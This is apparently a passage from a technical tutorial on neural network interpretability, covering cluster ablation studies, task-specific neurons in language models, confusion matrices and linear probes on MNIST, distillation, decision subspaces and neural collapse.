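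### Importance and coherence

Hod and colleagues asked whether the clusters do anything. They trained five MLPs of the same design and divided each into 16 clusters in four ways, using either weights or correlations and clustering either the whole network at once or one layer at a time. Because a cluster can span several layers, they studied its neurons in each layer separately. For each of these smaller clusters, they chose 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer.

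They measured two properties. Importance is the fall in test accuracy when they ablate the whole cluster. Coherence is the degree to which its neurons respond to, or serve, the same thing, and one measure of it is the range of the damage across digits:

range = (largest fall in accuracy on any digit) − (smallest fall on any digit)

Suppose that removing one group of neurons lowers accuracy on 7s by 30 percentage points and doesn't affect other digits, while removing another lowers accuracy on every digit by 3 points. Both removals lower overall accuracy by about 3 points, but the difference between the largest and smallest drops across digits is 30 points for the first group and 0 for the second.

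Hod and colleagues also measured a cluster's coherence by optimising an image to drive all its neurons together as strongly as possible, counting large negative totals as well as positive ones. If one image can drive them all strongly, they probably respond to related features.

Next, they ranked each cluster among its 19 random groups and converted the rank into a number p. A cluster that does more damage than all 19 gets p = 0.025, the next rank gets 0.075, and so on up to 0.975. The Fisher statistic combines the n clusters of a network:

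F = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n

If clusters were no different from random groups, all twenty values of p would be equally likely and F would average 0.98. The highest possible F is 3.69, which occurs when every cluster beats all its random groups.

For accuracy, F was between 1.46 and 2.13 for the four ways of clustering the MNIST MLPs, far above chance. For the range of damage across digits, it was between 0.91 and 1.03. Unusually many clusters are therefore important to the network, but removing them doesn't concentrate the damage on particular digits more than removing random neurons does. If each digit had its own cluster, the range should have been unusually large.

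A few clusters could still be digit-specific. F combines all four hidden layers, so it could miss such clusters in the last layer. Hod and colleagues also gave each optimised image to the network and checked whether the output probabilities concentrated on a single digit. This happened more often than chance for three of the four clustering methods, although F was only 1.12 to 1.23. A cluster may also respond to a stroke that several digits share. Consistent with this, the clusters did better than random groups on the optimised-image measure, with F between 1.21 and 1.36.

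### Why the average effects are smaller

F is much more sensitive to clusters at the top of the ranking than at the bottom. A cluster that does more damage than all 19 of its random groups adds 3.69 to the sum, while one that does less damage than all 19 adds 0.03. If four of ten clusters are of the first kind and six are of the second, F is 1.49, even though most of the clusters are unusually unimportant.

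Hod and colleagues therefore also calculated an effect measure, the average over clusters of

2x / (x + μ)

where x is the damage from removing the cluster and μ is the average damage from removing its random groups. It equals 1 if the two are the same. In the example, suppose that the four important clusters do three times the average damage and the other six do a fifth of it. The important ones score 1.5 and the others 0.33, so the effect measure is 0.8.

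The MNIST MLPs show a similar pattern. For clusters based on correlations, the effects on accuracy were 0.88 and 0.93, although F was well above chance. For clusters based on weights, they were 1.06 and 1.12, with only the second clearly above 1. On the optimised-image measure, no effect exceeded 1.03, an advantage of about 5% over random groups.

The effect measure is also biased. If one cluster does twice the average damage and another does none, their mean damage is average, but they score 1.33 and 0, for an effect of 0.67. A value below 1 can therefore reflect variation among clusters rather than their average importance. The score that random groups get when treated as clusters would be a fairer baseline than 1.

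Neurons that duplicate one another may explain why some clusters are important. Clustering tends to put duplicates together, so removing the cluster removes every copy, while removing a random group usually leaves some in place. Hod and colleagues reply that correlations should detect duplicates better than weights do, but clusters based on correlations were not reliably more important than those based on weights, and on the MNIST MLPs they were less important. They also trained networks on CIFAR-10 without dropout or an L2 penalty, a change that should reduce duplication. F for accuracy rose for the clusters based on correlations and fell for those based on weights, so duplication may still be part of the explanation. A group of duplicates is still worth finding, since ablating single neurons would miss it.

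*Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* also tried to trace how information passes between clusters, in an MLP trained on Fashion-MNIST, by ablating two important clusters in different layers. If removing one does little further damage once the other is gone, the paper infers that information flows from one to the other. This is plausible, but two clusters on separate paths could produce the same result if the same images depend on both.

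### Networks for photographs

The ranges in this table cover the four clustering methods. Hod and colleagues trained five networks of each kind for MNIST and CIFAR-10 but used one pretrained network of each ImageNet design. VGG and ResNet are two families of deep CNNs.

| Network | F, accuracy | F, range across classes | F, optimised image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, MNIST | 1.46–2.13 | 0.91–1.03 | 1.21–1.36 |
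| CNN, MNIST | 1.10–1.73 | 0.70–0.94 | 1.02–1.10 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.15–1.56 | 0.97–2.12 | 1.00–2.67 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 1.66–2.54 | 0.49–0.70 | 1.72–1.90 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 1.29–1.42 | 0.92–1.13 | Not measured |

Important clusters appear in every kind of network. In VGG-16, the effect measure is 1.06 to 1.21, so the typical cluster also matters more than a random group. The damage in VGG-16 was spread unusually evenly over the classes, whereas class-specific clusters would concentrate it in a few.

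CIFAR-10 is the exception. Clusters based on weights had an F for range of 2.12 when Hod and colleagues clustered the whole network, and close to 2 when they used 8 or 12 clusters instead of 16. Some of these clusters affect particular classes, but the effect measure of 0.41 suggests that most do not. On the optimised-image measure, one image could drive a cluster based on correlations roughly twice as strongly as a random group, while the MNIST CNNs showed nothing comparable.

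Hod and colleagues present their method as a way to screen for groups worth examining, because a cluster's importance and coherence don't reveal what it computes. The clusters also depend on the choice of graph. Lange found little agreement between clusters of neurons that respond similarly to inputs and clusters of neurons with similar effects on the output.

### Modularity in larger models

*Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks* (Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) adapted the spectral method to single layers and measured the share of squared weight that lies inside clusters. With two clusters, the share was about 0.6 in an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, compared with 0.5 for random clusters. Results were similar for Pythia-70m, a small language model.

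They then added a reward for this share to the training of several models, using four arbitrarily fixed groups of neurons. In the CIFAR-10 network, one group was necessary and nearly sufficient for recognising trucks, but groups in a network trained without the reward also specialised in particular classes. In Gemma, a language model trained further on chemistry problems, groups hardly specialised with or without the reward. Separating the groups did make the circuits for particular classes smaller in the CIFAR-10 network, which could make them easier to study. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman likewise found that separating the connections in small networks does not generally make modules specialise unless the separation is extreme.

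Evidence of specialisation is stronger when researchers start from tasks instead of connections. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, studied six language models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each task consists of pairs of nearly identical questions with different answers. They scored each neuron by

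(activation on one question − activation on the other) × gradient

where the gradient is that of the difference between the logits of the two answers. This estimates how much the neuron contributes to the correct answer. For each task, they selected the top 0.1% of neurons.

Tasks in the same domain shared 12.9% of these neurons on average, while tasks in different domains shared 3.0%. When Han and colleagues replaced the activations of one task's neurons with those from the alternative question, accuracy fell by 25.9% on other tasks in the same domain and by 2.5% on tasks outside it. Language neurons were the most selective. Replacing their activations lowered accuracy by 20.4% on other language tasks and by less than 0.5% elsewhere. For physical reasoning, the drops were 16.0% and 4.1%.

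These groups need not be clusters as Filan and colleagues define them, because the neurons are selected without regard to how strongly they connect to one another. The tasks also differ from one another far more than the ten digits do. A digit classifier can use the same stroke detectors for several digits, but a language model is less likely to use the same neurons for subject–verb agreement and for buoyancy.

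*Discovering Decoupled Functional Modules in Large Language Models* (2026) divides the neurons of a model with 3 billion parameters into 10 to 20 modules, with labels such as programming and writing. With 20 modules, writing splits into creative, formal and professional writing. The labels come from a language model's summaries of texts that strongly activate each module, so they are open to the same objections as top images.

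Similar questions may also activate the same neurons for reasons unrelated to learning. Han and colleagues addressed this with GPT-2, which could not do the reasoning tasks. Its neurons separated language from reasoning but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning. However, GPT-2 is trained, and an untrained model gives a different kind of baseline. In *Pre-carved Niches*, Li and Li (2026) applied the same scoring to a 410-million-parameter model before any training, using the top 1% of neurons. Two closely related grammar tasks already shared 15% of their neurons, compared with 1% expected by chance. Within about 80 training steps, the share rose to more than 50%.

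## Which digits are confused, and at which layer they separate

To learn how a network tells a 4 from a 9, a researcher can start with its mistakes, since clusters of neurons in MNIST networks showed little specialisation in particular digits. A confusion matrix shows which digits the full network mixes up, and a linear probe produces the same kind of table for any hidden layer.

### Reading a confusion matrix

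Boyd and Vandenberghe, in *Least squares classification*, give complete confusion matrices for two classifiers on the 10,000 MNIST test images. The first is a linear classifier on the pixels. The second also receives 5,000 features, each the ReLU of a randomly weighted sum of pixels. This is equivalent to a network with 5,000 hidden neurons whose input weights are random and fixed, plus direct connections from the pixels to the logits. Only the weights into the logits are trained.

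The linear classifier misreads 14% of the images. That is worse than the 8% or so of a linear classifier trained with softmax, because least squares also penalises a score for being right by too wide a margin. The second classifier misreads 2.6%. These are their answers for the 1,009 nines:

| Answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 16 | 10 | 3 | 17 | 80 | 0 | 1 | 75 | 4 | 803 |
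| With random neurons | 4 | 3 | 1 | 12 | 11 | 7 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 964 |

When the linear classifier misreads a 9, it usually reads it as a 4 or a 7. The next table shows errors in both directions for five pairs of digits. The first number in each cell is how many images of the smaller digit were read as the larger one, and the second is the reverse.

| Pair | Linear | With random neurons |
|---|---|---|
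| 4 and 9 | 46, 80 | 13, 11 |
| 3 and 5 | 16, 74 | 13, 5 |
| 2 and 7 | 22, 14 | 7, 12 |
| 7 and 9 | 49, 75 | 10, 3 |
| 1 and 7 | 1, 43 | 0, 8 |

To rank pairs fairly when the classes differ in size, *Confusion-Adaptive Margin Learning for Handwritten Letter Recognition* (2026) averages the error rates in the two directions:

rᵢⱼ = ½ (Mᵢⱼ / Nᵢ + Mⱼᵢ / Nⱼ)

Mᵢⱼ is the number of images of digit i that the classifier reads as j, and Nᵢ is the number of images of i. The linear classifier reads 46 of the 982 images of 4 as 9, and 80 of the 1,009 images of 9 as 4. The average of the two rates is ½ (46/982 + 80/1,009) = 6.3%.

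The average hides an asymmetry that comes from the linear classifier rather than from how people write the digits. The classifier takes 74 fives for 3s but only 16 threes for 5s. It underrates 5 against most other digits, answering "5" only 742 times although the test set has 892 fives. A larger constant in the logit for 5 would reduce the first kind of error and increase the second. The second classifier answers "5" 905 times, and its corresponding error counts are 5 and 13. That small reversed imbalance could be chance, but the disappearance of the original one could not.

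Both classifiers read 7s as 1s far more often than 1s as 7s, even though the second answers "1" about as often as 1s appear (1,142 times for 1,135 ones). This is probably because some people write a 7 with hardly any top bar, while few people add a bar to a 1.

Which digit is hardest also depends on the classifier. The linear classifier misreads 26% of the 5s, its highest error rate for any digit. The classifier with random neurons misreads only 1.9% of them, and its error rate is lower only for 0 and 1. *The Misclassification Likelihood Matrix* (2024) reports that a CNN with 98.46% accuracy makes the most errors on 8 and the fewest on 0.

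More accurate networks make fewer errors, which leaves less evidence about which digits they confuse. Nouri (2025), in *A Sobel-Gradient MLP Baseline for Handwritten Character Recognition*, trained an MLP on maps of how sharply brightness changes from pixel to pixel. It classified 98.54% of 14,000 test images correctly. Its most common errors include 3 read as 8 (12 images), 4 as 9 and 9 as 4 (10 each), 5 as 3 (9) and 7 as 2 (8), which together make up about a quarter of all errors. A count of 10 can easily vary by three or so by chance, so the order of these pairs means little.

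### Linear probes

A confusion matrix describes the end of the computation. To look at an earlier stage, Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, attached a linear classifier to each layer:

1. Run the training images through the network and record the activations h of one layer.
2. Train a classifier, softmax(Wh + b), to name the digit from h. The network's own weights stay fixed.
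3. Measure the classifier's error on test images.
4. Repeat for the other layers and compare the errors.

Probe error usually falls with depth, even though a later layer can't contain more information about the digit than the earlier layer it is computed from. The probe measures how much of that information a weighted sum can extract, and a layer can make information easier to extract without adding any. In the earlier example, the answer is "yes" if exactly one of two inputs, x₁ and x₂, is on. No weighted sum of the two with a threshold gives that answer. But if a hidden neuron x₄ is on only when both inputs are on, then x₁ + x₂ − 2x₄ is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no".

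For MNIST, Alain and Bengio used a CNN with two convolutional and two fully connected layers, and put probes before and after every convolution, ReLU and pooling step. In the trained network, the probe error fell at almost every step. Even before training, when all the weights were random, the error fell from 8% on the pixels to 2% in the later layers, and the first ReLU contributed most of the improvement.

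As with Alpaydin's random neurons, 98% accuracy does not show that training put the information there. This CNN reaches 98% untrained, so training can add at most two percentage points. Training can improve accuracy more on harder data. In ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet, the probe error fell from 99% on the pixels to 31% after the last block.

Probes can also reveal faults that don't show up in the loss. Alain and Bengio built a 128-layer MLP for MNIST, too deep to train in the ordinary way, and added a connection that bypassed the first half. The network then learned the task, but the probes showed that no useful signal passed through the bypassed half.

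### A confusion matrix for every layer

A probe predicts a digit for each test image, so its predictions can be tabulated in a confusion matrix. A researcher can find the layer where two digits separate by comparing the entries for that pair in the matrices of successive layers.

Boyd and Vandenberghe's classifiers amount to the first two steps of such a series. The linear one is a probe on the pixels, and the other is a probe on the pixels and an untrained hidden layer together. Adding the untrained layer reduces errors between 4 and 9 from 126 to 24 and errors between 5 and 8 from 78 to 6, but it reduces errors between 2 and 7 only from 36 to 19.

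*Categorical Perception* (2020) compared the two 256-neuron hidden layers of an MLP before and after training, without using probes. It used a series of images that gradually changes from a 4 to a 9 and measured how far the activations move between neighbouring images. This distance was roughly constant along the series before training, but afterwards it had a clear peak where the network's answer changes from 4 to 9. The boundary was sharper in the deeper layer, so the network seems to separate this pair over both layers.

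With ten digits, one can read the matrices directly. With 100 classes, each matrix has 9,900 cells for errors. Fröhlich, Heinlein and colleagues (2026), in *The Confusion is Real*, developed a method for this case called GRAPHIC. They applied it to CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet (200 classes), and remark that confusions in datasets with very few classes offer few new insights. Their networks were a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a set of patches. The method has four steps:

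1. At intervals during training, train a probe on each chosen layer, using 80% of the training images.
2. Run the probe on images it has not seen, and record the share Cᵢⱼ of class i that it reads as class j.
3. Drop the correct answers, and treat the rest as a graph in which an arrow of strength Cᵢⱼ runs from class i to class j.
4. Divide the classes into groups that maximise the modularity Q.

Modularity compares the confusion inside the groups with the amount expected by chance:

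Q = (1/t) × Σ (Cᵢⱼ − outᵢ × inⱼ / t), summed over i and j in the same group

Here t is the total strength of all arrows, outᵢ is the strength of those leaving class i, and inⱼ is the strength of those arriving at class j. If we keep only the digits 3, 4, 5 and 9 from the linear classifier's matrix and group them as {3, 5} and {4, 9}, 74% of the confusion falls within the groups, against 50% expected by chance, so Q is 0.24. Fröhlich and colleagues treat values above 0.3 as evidence of meaningful groups. With two equally large groups, Q can never exceed 0.5, which is one reason the method suits datasets with many classes.

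A probe trained on the true labels measures how separable the classes are in a layer, and early in the network's training it can outperform the network. A probe trained on the network's own answers also learns the network's mistakes. Fröhlich and colleagues prefer to use the network's answers when studying what it has learned so far.

After one pass through the training images, ResNet-50 was right 3% of the time and gave a few answers far too often, mainly "keyboard", "sea" and "possum". With the training images in a different order, "road" and "bear" replaced "sea" and "possum". By the end of training, accuracy was 70% and the confusions formed recognisable groups, such as people, trees and animals. A division into natural and man-made things matched the confusions fairly well from the first pass, while random groups of the same sizes did not match them at all.

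Probing intermediate layers can reveal confusions that are easy to miss in the last layers. In the second of ResNet-50's four stages, for example, the probe often classified flatfish as men, but not men as flatfish. Many of the flatfish photographs show an angler holding the fish. In the last stage, flatfish were no longer grouped with the human classes, and the remaining link was weak enough to overlook.

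In the early layers of the vision transformer, probe accuracy first rose during training and then fell. This happened in versions with 4, 8 and 12 layers and on both datasets.

### Confusion caused by the data or by the model

Any classifier will struggle to distinguish a 4 from a 9 when they are written almost identically. Other confusions arise because a particular model doesn't use something that is clearly visible in the image. One can distinguish these two kinds of confusion by testing different models on the same images or by changing the images given to one model.

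*Few-Shot Learning of a Graph-Based Neural Network Model Without Backpropagation* (Lapin, Bokhan and Parzhyn, 2025) describes a very different model, which thins a digit to its skeleton and represents it as a graph of end points, corners, crossings and the lines between them. It merges five or six examples of each writing style into one stored graph. For a new image, it picks the stored graph with the smallest edit distance from the image's graph. It correctly classified 82% of 5,467 images, which included only the digits 1, 2, 3, 6, 7 and 9.

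The program took 152 of 948 twos for 3s, but only 28 of 983 threes for 2s. Boyd and Vandenberghe's classifiers show no such imbalance, with corresponding counts of 26 and 22 for one and 3 and 3 for the other. The program's confusion comes largely from the way it describes digits. Its stored graph for 3 and one of its two for 2 have the same number of lines, corners and end points, so only details such as the position and direction of the strokes distinguish them.

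The program also misread 118 sevens as ones. It misread only about 35 ones in total, so it must have made the reverse error much less often, as the other two classifiers did. Since three such different systems show the same imbalance, the cause is probably in the handwriting.

Lapin and colleagues left out 4 and 5, but several other systems have trouble telling 4 and 9 apart. Both of Boyd and Vandenberghe's classifiers confuse this pair most often. *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (2012) also reports that it was the most common source of error for a group of CNNs on a larger collection of NIST digits.

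Poor light can also cause confusion, because the sensor may never record the detail that separates two classes. Ma, Laydevant and colleagues (2026), in *Machine vision with small numbers of detected photons per inference*, projected trained light patterns onto each image and classified it from individually detected photons. They reached 97% accuracy on MNIST with an average of 29 photons, and 86% with 8.6. In simulated pictures from Fashion-MNIST, items with similar outlines, such as sneakers and ankle boots, became indistinguishable at light levels where trousers and bags were still recognisable. *Probing neural networks with t-SNE, class-specific projections and a guided tour* (2021) found that a large CNN also commonly confused sneakers and ankle boots in normal images. The shared outline explains both results better than any peculiarity of the two systems.

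Classifiers often confuse 2 and 7, but this confusion may be avoidable. Hajnal found a weighted sum of pixels that separates all 14,283 twos and sevens in the training and test sets combined. His program had the test labels when it found that sum, so a classifier that learns only from the training images might not find it.

In *Multi-Subspace Neural Network for Image Recognition* (2020), the 7s that the network misread as 2s all have a horizontal line through the stem, which it may treat as the base of a 2. Most of the 2s that it misread as 7s have a flattened upper curve, which may explain the error. An easy test would be to erase the line from those 7s and run them again.

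Fröhlich and colleagues did a similar test with trees. ResNet-50 often confused maples with oaks, and in CIFAR-100 the maples tend to have autumn leaves while the oaks tend to be green. When they turned three autumn maples green, the network no longer classified any of them as maples and classified two as oaks. Giving five oaks autumn colours changed two of the predictions to "maple". The sample is tiny, but the results support leaf colour as a cause of the confusion. Both the misleading colour pattern in the dataset and the network's reliance on it contributed.

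People can help identify ambiguous labels. Fröhlich and colleagues asked 31 participants to label images of men, women, boys, girls and babies, and the participants confused boys, girls and babies as the network did, but less often. Some MNIST images are also unclear. *Class maps for visualizing classification results* (2020) describes a classifier that misclassified 151 of 5,958 twos. Several of those selected for inspection were very poorly written, including one that was almost a closed circle and was classified as a 0.

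Ambiguous images are too few to explain most errors on MNIST. The best ensemble of CNNs misreads only about nine test images, compared with 264 for Boyd and Vandenberghe's second classifier. Similar handwriting explains why that classifier often confuses pairs like 4 and 9, but a better model can read nearly all of the misread images.

### Probabilities for the wrong digits

A confusion matrix records only the network's final answer for each image, but the network also gives a probability to every wrong digit, even when its answer is right. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, argue that these probabilities contain much of what a network has learned. For example, the network may give one 2 a one-in-a-million probability of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion probability of being a 7, and reverse these for another 2, which shows that the first looks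 more like a 3 and the second more like a 7.

Probabilities this small have almost no effect on the training loss. Hinton and colleagues therefore divide the logits by a number T, the temperature, before they apply softmax:

pₖ = exp(zₖ/T) / (exp(z₀/T) + … + exp(z₉/T))

Suppose the logits for 3 and 7 are 14 and 21 below the logit for 2. At a softmax temperature of T = 1, the probabilities of 3 and 7 are about one in a million and one in a billion. At T = 20, counting only these three digits, they are 27% and 19%, and 2 has the remaining 54%.

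In distillation, a small network (the student) learns to reproduce these softened probabilities as computed by a larger network (the teacher). The MNIST teacher had two hidden layers of 1,200 neurons and made 67 errors on the test set. A student with layers of 800 neurons made 146 errors when it learned only from the labels, and 74 when it also had to match the teacher's softened probabilities at T = 20.

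Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student still recognised 877 of the 1,010 threes in the test set (87%), because the teacher's outputs for other digits include a probability for 3. When the teacher gives a 2 or an 8 a high probability of being a 3, the student can learn something about the shape of a 3 from that image.

Most of the remaining errors occurred because the constant in the student's logit for 3 was too low. Adding 3.5 to it allowed the student to recognise 98.6% of the 3s. This figure is the more famous one, but it is somewhat optimistic because Hinton and colleagues chose 3.5 to give the best overall result on the test set. The change also raised the errors on the other nine digits from 73 to 95. The teacher had trained on 3s, so the experiment shows that a student can learn about a digit from a teacher's soft outputs, not that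 a network can work out an unknown digit by itself.

A student trained only on 7s and 8s misclassified 47.3% of the test images. A similar correction to the constants for 7 and 8 reduced the error to 13.2%, so training on two digits was enough to transfer a good deal of information about the other eight.

*Subclass Distillation* (2020) tested whether a teacher network can pass on distinctions that are absent from its training labels. The labels only separated the digits 0–4 from 5–9, but the teacher had ten outputs, five for each group, and could divide each group's images among its five outputs in any way. An MLP student had an error rate of 1.57% when trained on the labels, 1.23% with ordinary distillation and 0.93% when trained to match all ten outputs.

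Averaging the soft outputs over all images of each digit gives a confusion matrix based on 10,000 images instead of a hundred or so mistakes. Hinton and colleagues point out that training hardly constrains logits far below the average, so the smallest values may be mostly noise.

### Information that the network does not use

The main objection to probes is that they show what someone could read from a layer, which may differ from what the network uses. In the clearest example, a probe classified digits from the untrained CNN's later layers with 98% accuracy, while the network's own random output layer could only have performed at chance.

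Low probe accuracy can also mislead. *Probing neural networks with t-SNE, class-specific projections and a guided tour* reports on a CNN for CIFAR-10 in which layer 2 had the highest Shapley value, meaning the largest average contribution to the final accuracy over different combinations of layers. Yet the accuracy of a probe on layer 2 fell far below the network's final accuracy. As with the first-layer neurons in Amjad and colleagues' MLPs, an early layer can matter for the features it supplies to later ones.

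One response is a control task, in which the researcher gives the images arbitrary labels and trains the same kind of probe on them. If the probe does nearly as well as on the real labels, it is powerful enough to memorise, and its success on the real labels means little. Alain and Bengio warn about memorisation for layers with very many neurons. It is a minor danger for a 256-neuron layer on MNIST, where the probe has 2,570 parameters and 60,000 images to fit. A control task can't show whether the network uses the information the probe finds.

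An intervention can. Let d be the direction that the probe uses to distinguish 4 from 9, the difference between its weights for the two digits. The researcher removes the part of each activation pattern that lies along d,

h′ = h − ((h · d) / (d · d)) d

and lets the rest of the network continue from h′. In the two-neuron example from the introduction, d is (1, −1). The thin 4 had activations (2, 1) and the thin 9 had (1, 2), and both become (1.5, 1.5). If the network relied on this difference, it can no longer tell them apart. If its later weights used only the sum A + B, its answers stay the same.

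On MNIST, comparing the confusion matrices before and after the removal would show whether errors between 4 and 9 rise more than other errors, and more than they do after removing a random direction. As with single neurons, some of the added errors may occur because the removal produces activations unlike those seen in training. A negative result is also inconclusive, because the network may encode the same distinction along a second direction, which a new probe trained on h′ would detect.

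Researchers now commonly use probes on language models to detect, for example, whether a statement is false or a request is harmful. The objection that the model may not use the information a probe detects matters less if the probe only has to raise an alarm, but a claim about why the model gave an answer needs an intervention. A probe used as an alarm can still have the weakness that ResNet-50 had with maples, since it may have learned a topic or turn of phrase that went with the harmful requests in its training data, and fail when the wording changes.

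## The nine dimensions that decide the digit

A linear probe can find information in a layer even if the network doesn't use it. For the last hidden layer, we can calculate exactly which part of the activations affects the answer. In a digit classifier, this part has at most nine dimensions, even if the layer has thousands of neurons.

### Why nine

The logits are z = Vh + c, where h is the list of activations in the last hidden layer. Let vₖ be the row of V with the weights into the logit for digit k. Dividing one softmax probability by another cancels their common denominator:

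pⱼ / pₖ = exp(zⱼ − zₖ) = exp((vⱼ − vₖ) · h + cⱼ − cₖ)

The probabilities add up to 1, so these ratios determine all ten of them. The activations affect the ratios only through the differences between rows. All 45 differences can be built from nine of them, v₁ − v₀ to v₉ − v₀. For example, v₇ − v₄ is (v₇ − v₀) − (v₄ − v₀). Moving h at right angles to all nine therefore doesn't change any probability.

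In a layer of 256 neurons, 247 dimensions normally have no effect on which digit the network chooses. 246 of them change no logit, and the other raises all ten logits by the same amount. *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zöngür, Hesse and Roth, 2025) explains this for classifiers in general. A two-class network has only one dimension that matters, so it is convenient to study with PCA.

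A layer of three neurons and three possible digits is small enough to check by hand. Suppose that all constants are zero and an image produces the activations (2, 0, 1). The weights into each logit add up to 3, so adding 1 to every activation raises every logit by 3 and changes no probability. Only the plane at right angles to (1, 1, 1) matters. The activations split into (1, −1, 0), which lies in that plane, and (1, 1, 1), which doesn't:

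| Digit | Weights | Logit from (2, 0, 1) | Logit from (1, −1, 0) | Logit from (1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | (2, 0, 1) | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 7 | (0, 1, 2) | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| 9 | (1, 2, 0) | 2 | −1 | 3 |

The full activations and their component in the plane both give the digit 4 a probability of 91%. The remaining component gives each digit a probability of one third.

### Keeping or removing a subspace

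The matching experiment on an MNIST network puts the nine differences into the rows of a table D and calculates the part of h that lies in their subspace:

h′ = Dᵀ(DDᵀ)⁻¹Dh

The researcher replaces h with h′ to keep only the subspace, or with h − h′ to remove it, and measures accuracy. For this subspace, both results follow from the derivation, so the experiment only checks the program. Keeping the subspace leaves the probabilities unchanged. Removing it gives every image the same probabilities, so the network always answers with the digit that has the largest constant, and its accuracy lies between 8.92% (always "5") and 11.35% (always "1").

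It becomes informative when the researcher chooses the directions differently. Moreau, Vassilev and Chen (2021), in *When Neural Networks Using Different Sensors Create Similar Features*, did this with a CNN trained on CIFAR-10, whose last hidden layer has 64 neurons. They kept only some directions and had the output layer classify the images from those. The first ten PCA directions were enough for full accuracy, while ten random directions did worse. The ten directions along which the activations of two separately trained networks correlated most gave almost full accuracy, but the 32 least correlated directions were nearly useless.

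Moreau and colleagues then retrained the output layer on the reduced activations, making it a linear probe. The least correlated directions still did much worse than random ones, so they contained little information about the class.

PCA doesn't always find the directions that affect the network's answer. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, Zöngür and colleagues found that the direction that raises all logits equally overlapped more with the highest-variance PCA direction than with any other. Raising all logits equally doesn't change which one is largest, so much of the largest variation in that layer makes no difference to the answer.

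The ignored dimensions can still contain useful information. Zöngür and colleagues used them to detect images unlike anything in the training set. They split the activations of the ResNet-50 into a decisive part, which strongly affects the logits, and an ignored part, which has little or no effect on them, then compared each image with training images. When the unfamiliar images were very different from the training set, comparisons using the ignored part scored an unfamiliar image as stranger than a familiar one 92.7% of the time, compared with 87.8% for the whole layer and 76.3% for the decisive part. When the unfamiliar images resembled the training classes, the whole layer worked better than the ignored part.

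Their explanation is that training exerts no pressure along these directions, so the network behaves there much like one with random weights. This is probably too simple, because training does change the earlier layers that produce the activations. Ignored directions are useful in other networks too. *Understanding and Improving the Role of Projection Head in Self-Supervised Learning* (2022) examines networks trained without labels, with an extra linear layer at the end. On every dataset but ImageNet, it found that the part of the activations this layer ignores gave better classification than the layer's output.

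Removing the nine dimensions from an MNIST layer may not remove the information about the digit, since a new probe may be able to read it from the other 247. One response is to repeatedly train a new probe and remove the directions it uses. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) proves that this procedure can fail.

A first hidden layer of 32 neurons computes only 32 weighted sums of the 784 pixels, so at least 752 dimensions of the image also have no effect on it. *Null Space Properties of Neural Networks with Applications to Image Steganography* (Li and Short, 2024) uses such dimensions, on MNIST and other datasets, to make images that look like one class to a person but that the network classifies as another.

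### Neural collapse

The derivation shows what limits the output layer's use of the activations, but not how training arranges them. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) found that the activations approach a simple geometric pattern if training continues after the network classifies nearly every training image correctly.

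Let μₖ be the average of h over the training images of digit k, and let μ be the average of the ten μₖ. Write mₖ = μₖ − μ for the centred average. Neural collapse consists of four trends:

1. **The images of a digit shrink to their average.** For every training image of digit k, h − μₖ → 0.
2. **The averages spread out equally.** All mₖ approach the same length, and for every pair of digits (mⱼ · mₖ) / (‖mⱼ‖ ‖mₖ‖) → −1/9.
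3. **The final weights line up with the averages.** vₖ → a·mₖ, with the same positive number a for all digits.
4. **The decision becomes the nearest average.** The digit with the highest logit becomes the digit k with the smallest ‖h − μₖ‖.

The left side of the second formula is the cosine of the angle between two centred averages. Its limit follows from symmetry. If the ten mₖ all have length r and every pair has cosine q, the squared length of their sum is 10r² + 90r²q. The mₖ add up to zero, so this must be zero too, which gives q = −1/9, an angle of about 96 degrees. With three classes, the cosine is −1/2 and the averages are the corners of an equilateral triangle.

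The ten centred digit averages span at most nine dimensions. Once the weights line up with those averages, the same dimensions also decide which digit the network predicts.

The nearest-average rule follows from the other three properties. Expanding the squared distance gives

‖h − μₖ‖² = ‖h − μ‖² − 2(h − μ) · mₖ + ‖mₖ‖²

The first and last terms are the same for every digit, so the digit with the nearest average is the one with the largest (h − μ) · mₖ. With suitable constants, that digit also has the highest logit. Papyan and colleagues also proved that the first two properties imply the others if the output layer is optimal for the activations it receives.

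### The evidence on MNIST

Papyan and colleagues trained three CNN designs on each of seven image datasets. For MNIST they used VGG11, ResNet18 and DenseNet40, and trained each for 350 passes through a set of 5,000 images per digit. They counted the terminal phase of training as starting when training accuracy reached 99.9%, because a few mislabelled images can prevent a perfect score.

As training went on, the averages became more equal in length, the cosines between them approached −1/9, and the weights moved towards the averages. The variation within each digit kept shrinking long after the network had stopped making training errors. The number of test images on which the network and the nearest-average rule gave different answers tended towards zero.

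Results for MLPs are similar. In *Topological Neural Collapse*, Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto (2026) trained ten MNIST networks with six hidden layers of 4,096 neurons. In the last hidden layer, the standard measure of variation within digits fell from 1.25 before training to 0.004 after. A measure of how far the averages are from their ideal arrangement, where zero is a perfect match, fell from 0.70 to 0.27. The images of each digit had nearly merged along the directions that separate the averages, but the averages were still unevenly arranged.

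The standard measure of variation needs care. It is

tr(S_W S_B⁺) / 10

where S_W contains the variances and covariances within digits and S_B those of the averages. The symbol ⁺ marks a kind of inverse that ignores every direction in which the averages don't differ, and tr adds up the diagonal. The measure therefore covers only the nine dimensions spanned by the averages. It can fall to zero while the images of a digit still vary in the rest of the layer.

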